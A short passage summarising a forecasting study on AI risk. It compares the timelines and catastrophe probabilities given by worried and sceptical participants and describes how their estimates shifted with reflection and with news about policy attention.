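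Many of the sceptics disagreed with the worried group partly about how soon the danger would arrive. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction, which they thought about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

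People were poor at predicting their own changes of mind. The worried participants often said that new policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but three of the six who lowered their estimates during the study said this was because attention to AI risk was growing among policymakers and the public. Their answers also changed with more thought. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that the risk of existential catastrophe would rise to 37 per cent if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the figure was 17 per cent, lower than their starting estimate.
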